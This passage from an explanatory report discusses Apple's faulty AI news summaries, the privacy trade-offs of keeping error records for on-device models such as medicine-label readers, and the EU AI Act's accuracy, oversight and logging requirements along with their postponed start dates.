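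Apple made the change through a software update, iOS 18.3, so a phone that hadn't updated could keep summarizing the news unless its owner turned the feature off. Apple suspended only the news and entertainment categories and kept the feature for other apps, where an error was less likely to spread false news under a publisher's name.

heise online's *Faulty Apple Intelligence* points out that Apple's privacy promises make its AI features hard to improve. For email summaries, Apple later began writing artificial emails and having the phones of users who opt in pick the ones most like their real messages. Apple learns which artificial emails are picked most often and can test its models on similar ones. This makes the tests more realistic for common emails, but they are still unlikely to include the odd combination of headlines that causes a false summary.

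### Whether local models should keep more records

The best argument for keeping records is that the most dangerous errors are rare, and privacy-preserving totals hide rare events. If a phone tells someone to take ten times the right dose, an investigator needs the photo, what the model read from it, the model's confidence and the software build. Without them, the maker can't tell whether a bad photo or a faulty update caused the error, and the same error may injure someone else.

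The best argument against keeping a record is that people show a local model things they would not send to a company. A record of medicine photos can reveal a pregnancy or a psychiatric illness. Thieves can steal it, courts can demand it, and a violent partner who knows the phone's passcode can read it. Having no record protects the user better than any promise about how a company will use one.

Ang and Jiang describe a sealed environment for Android that is meant to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. Google plans to run the models themselves inside it in future. If only the final answer can leave the environment, the gate's scores and the readings the gate withheld will stay inside unless the designers allow for a safety record.

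A record that stays on the phone avoids some of the conflict. Apple offers a partial precedent by letting users export a report of the requests their device has sent to its servers. A label reader could keep an encrypted crop of the dose and the model's reading for 30 days, and the user could share them if something went wrong. Someone with access to the phone might still see the record, so the app should explain it during setup, lock it separately and let the user turn it off. The case for having it on by default is fairly strong for medicine doses, because the user may learn of an error only after taking the tablets, but much weaker for general photo descriptions.

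### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A general app that reads text aloud would probably not be high-risk, but an app sold for managing medication might be if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings or users, which can be achieved through backup or fail-safe plans, among other ways. A gate that prompts users to retake dark photos would fit that description well, but the article sets no error rate or severity level.

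Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. Telling a blind user to check the label would be poor oversight, because that user needs a spoken warning and a practical way to reach someone who can see the bottle. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so their makers could not choose to have no records.

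These duties don't apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the July 2026 amendment that postponed them. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as in hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. An old version of a medication app could therefore stay outside these rules for years.
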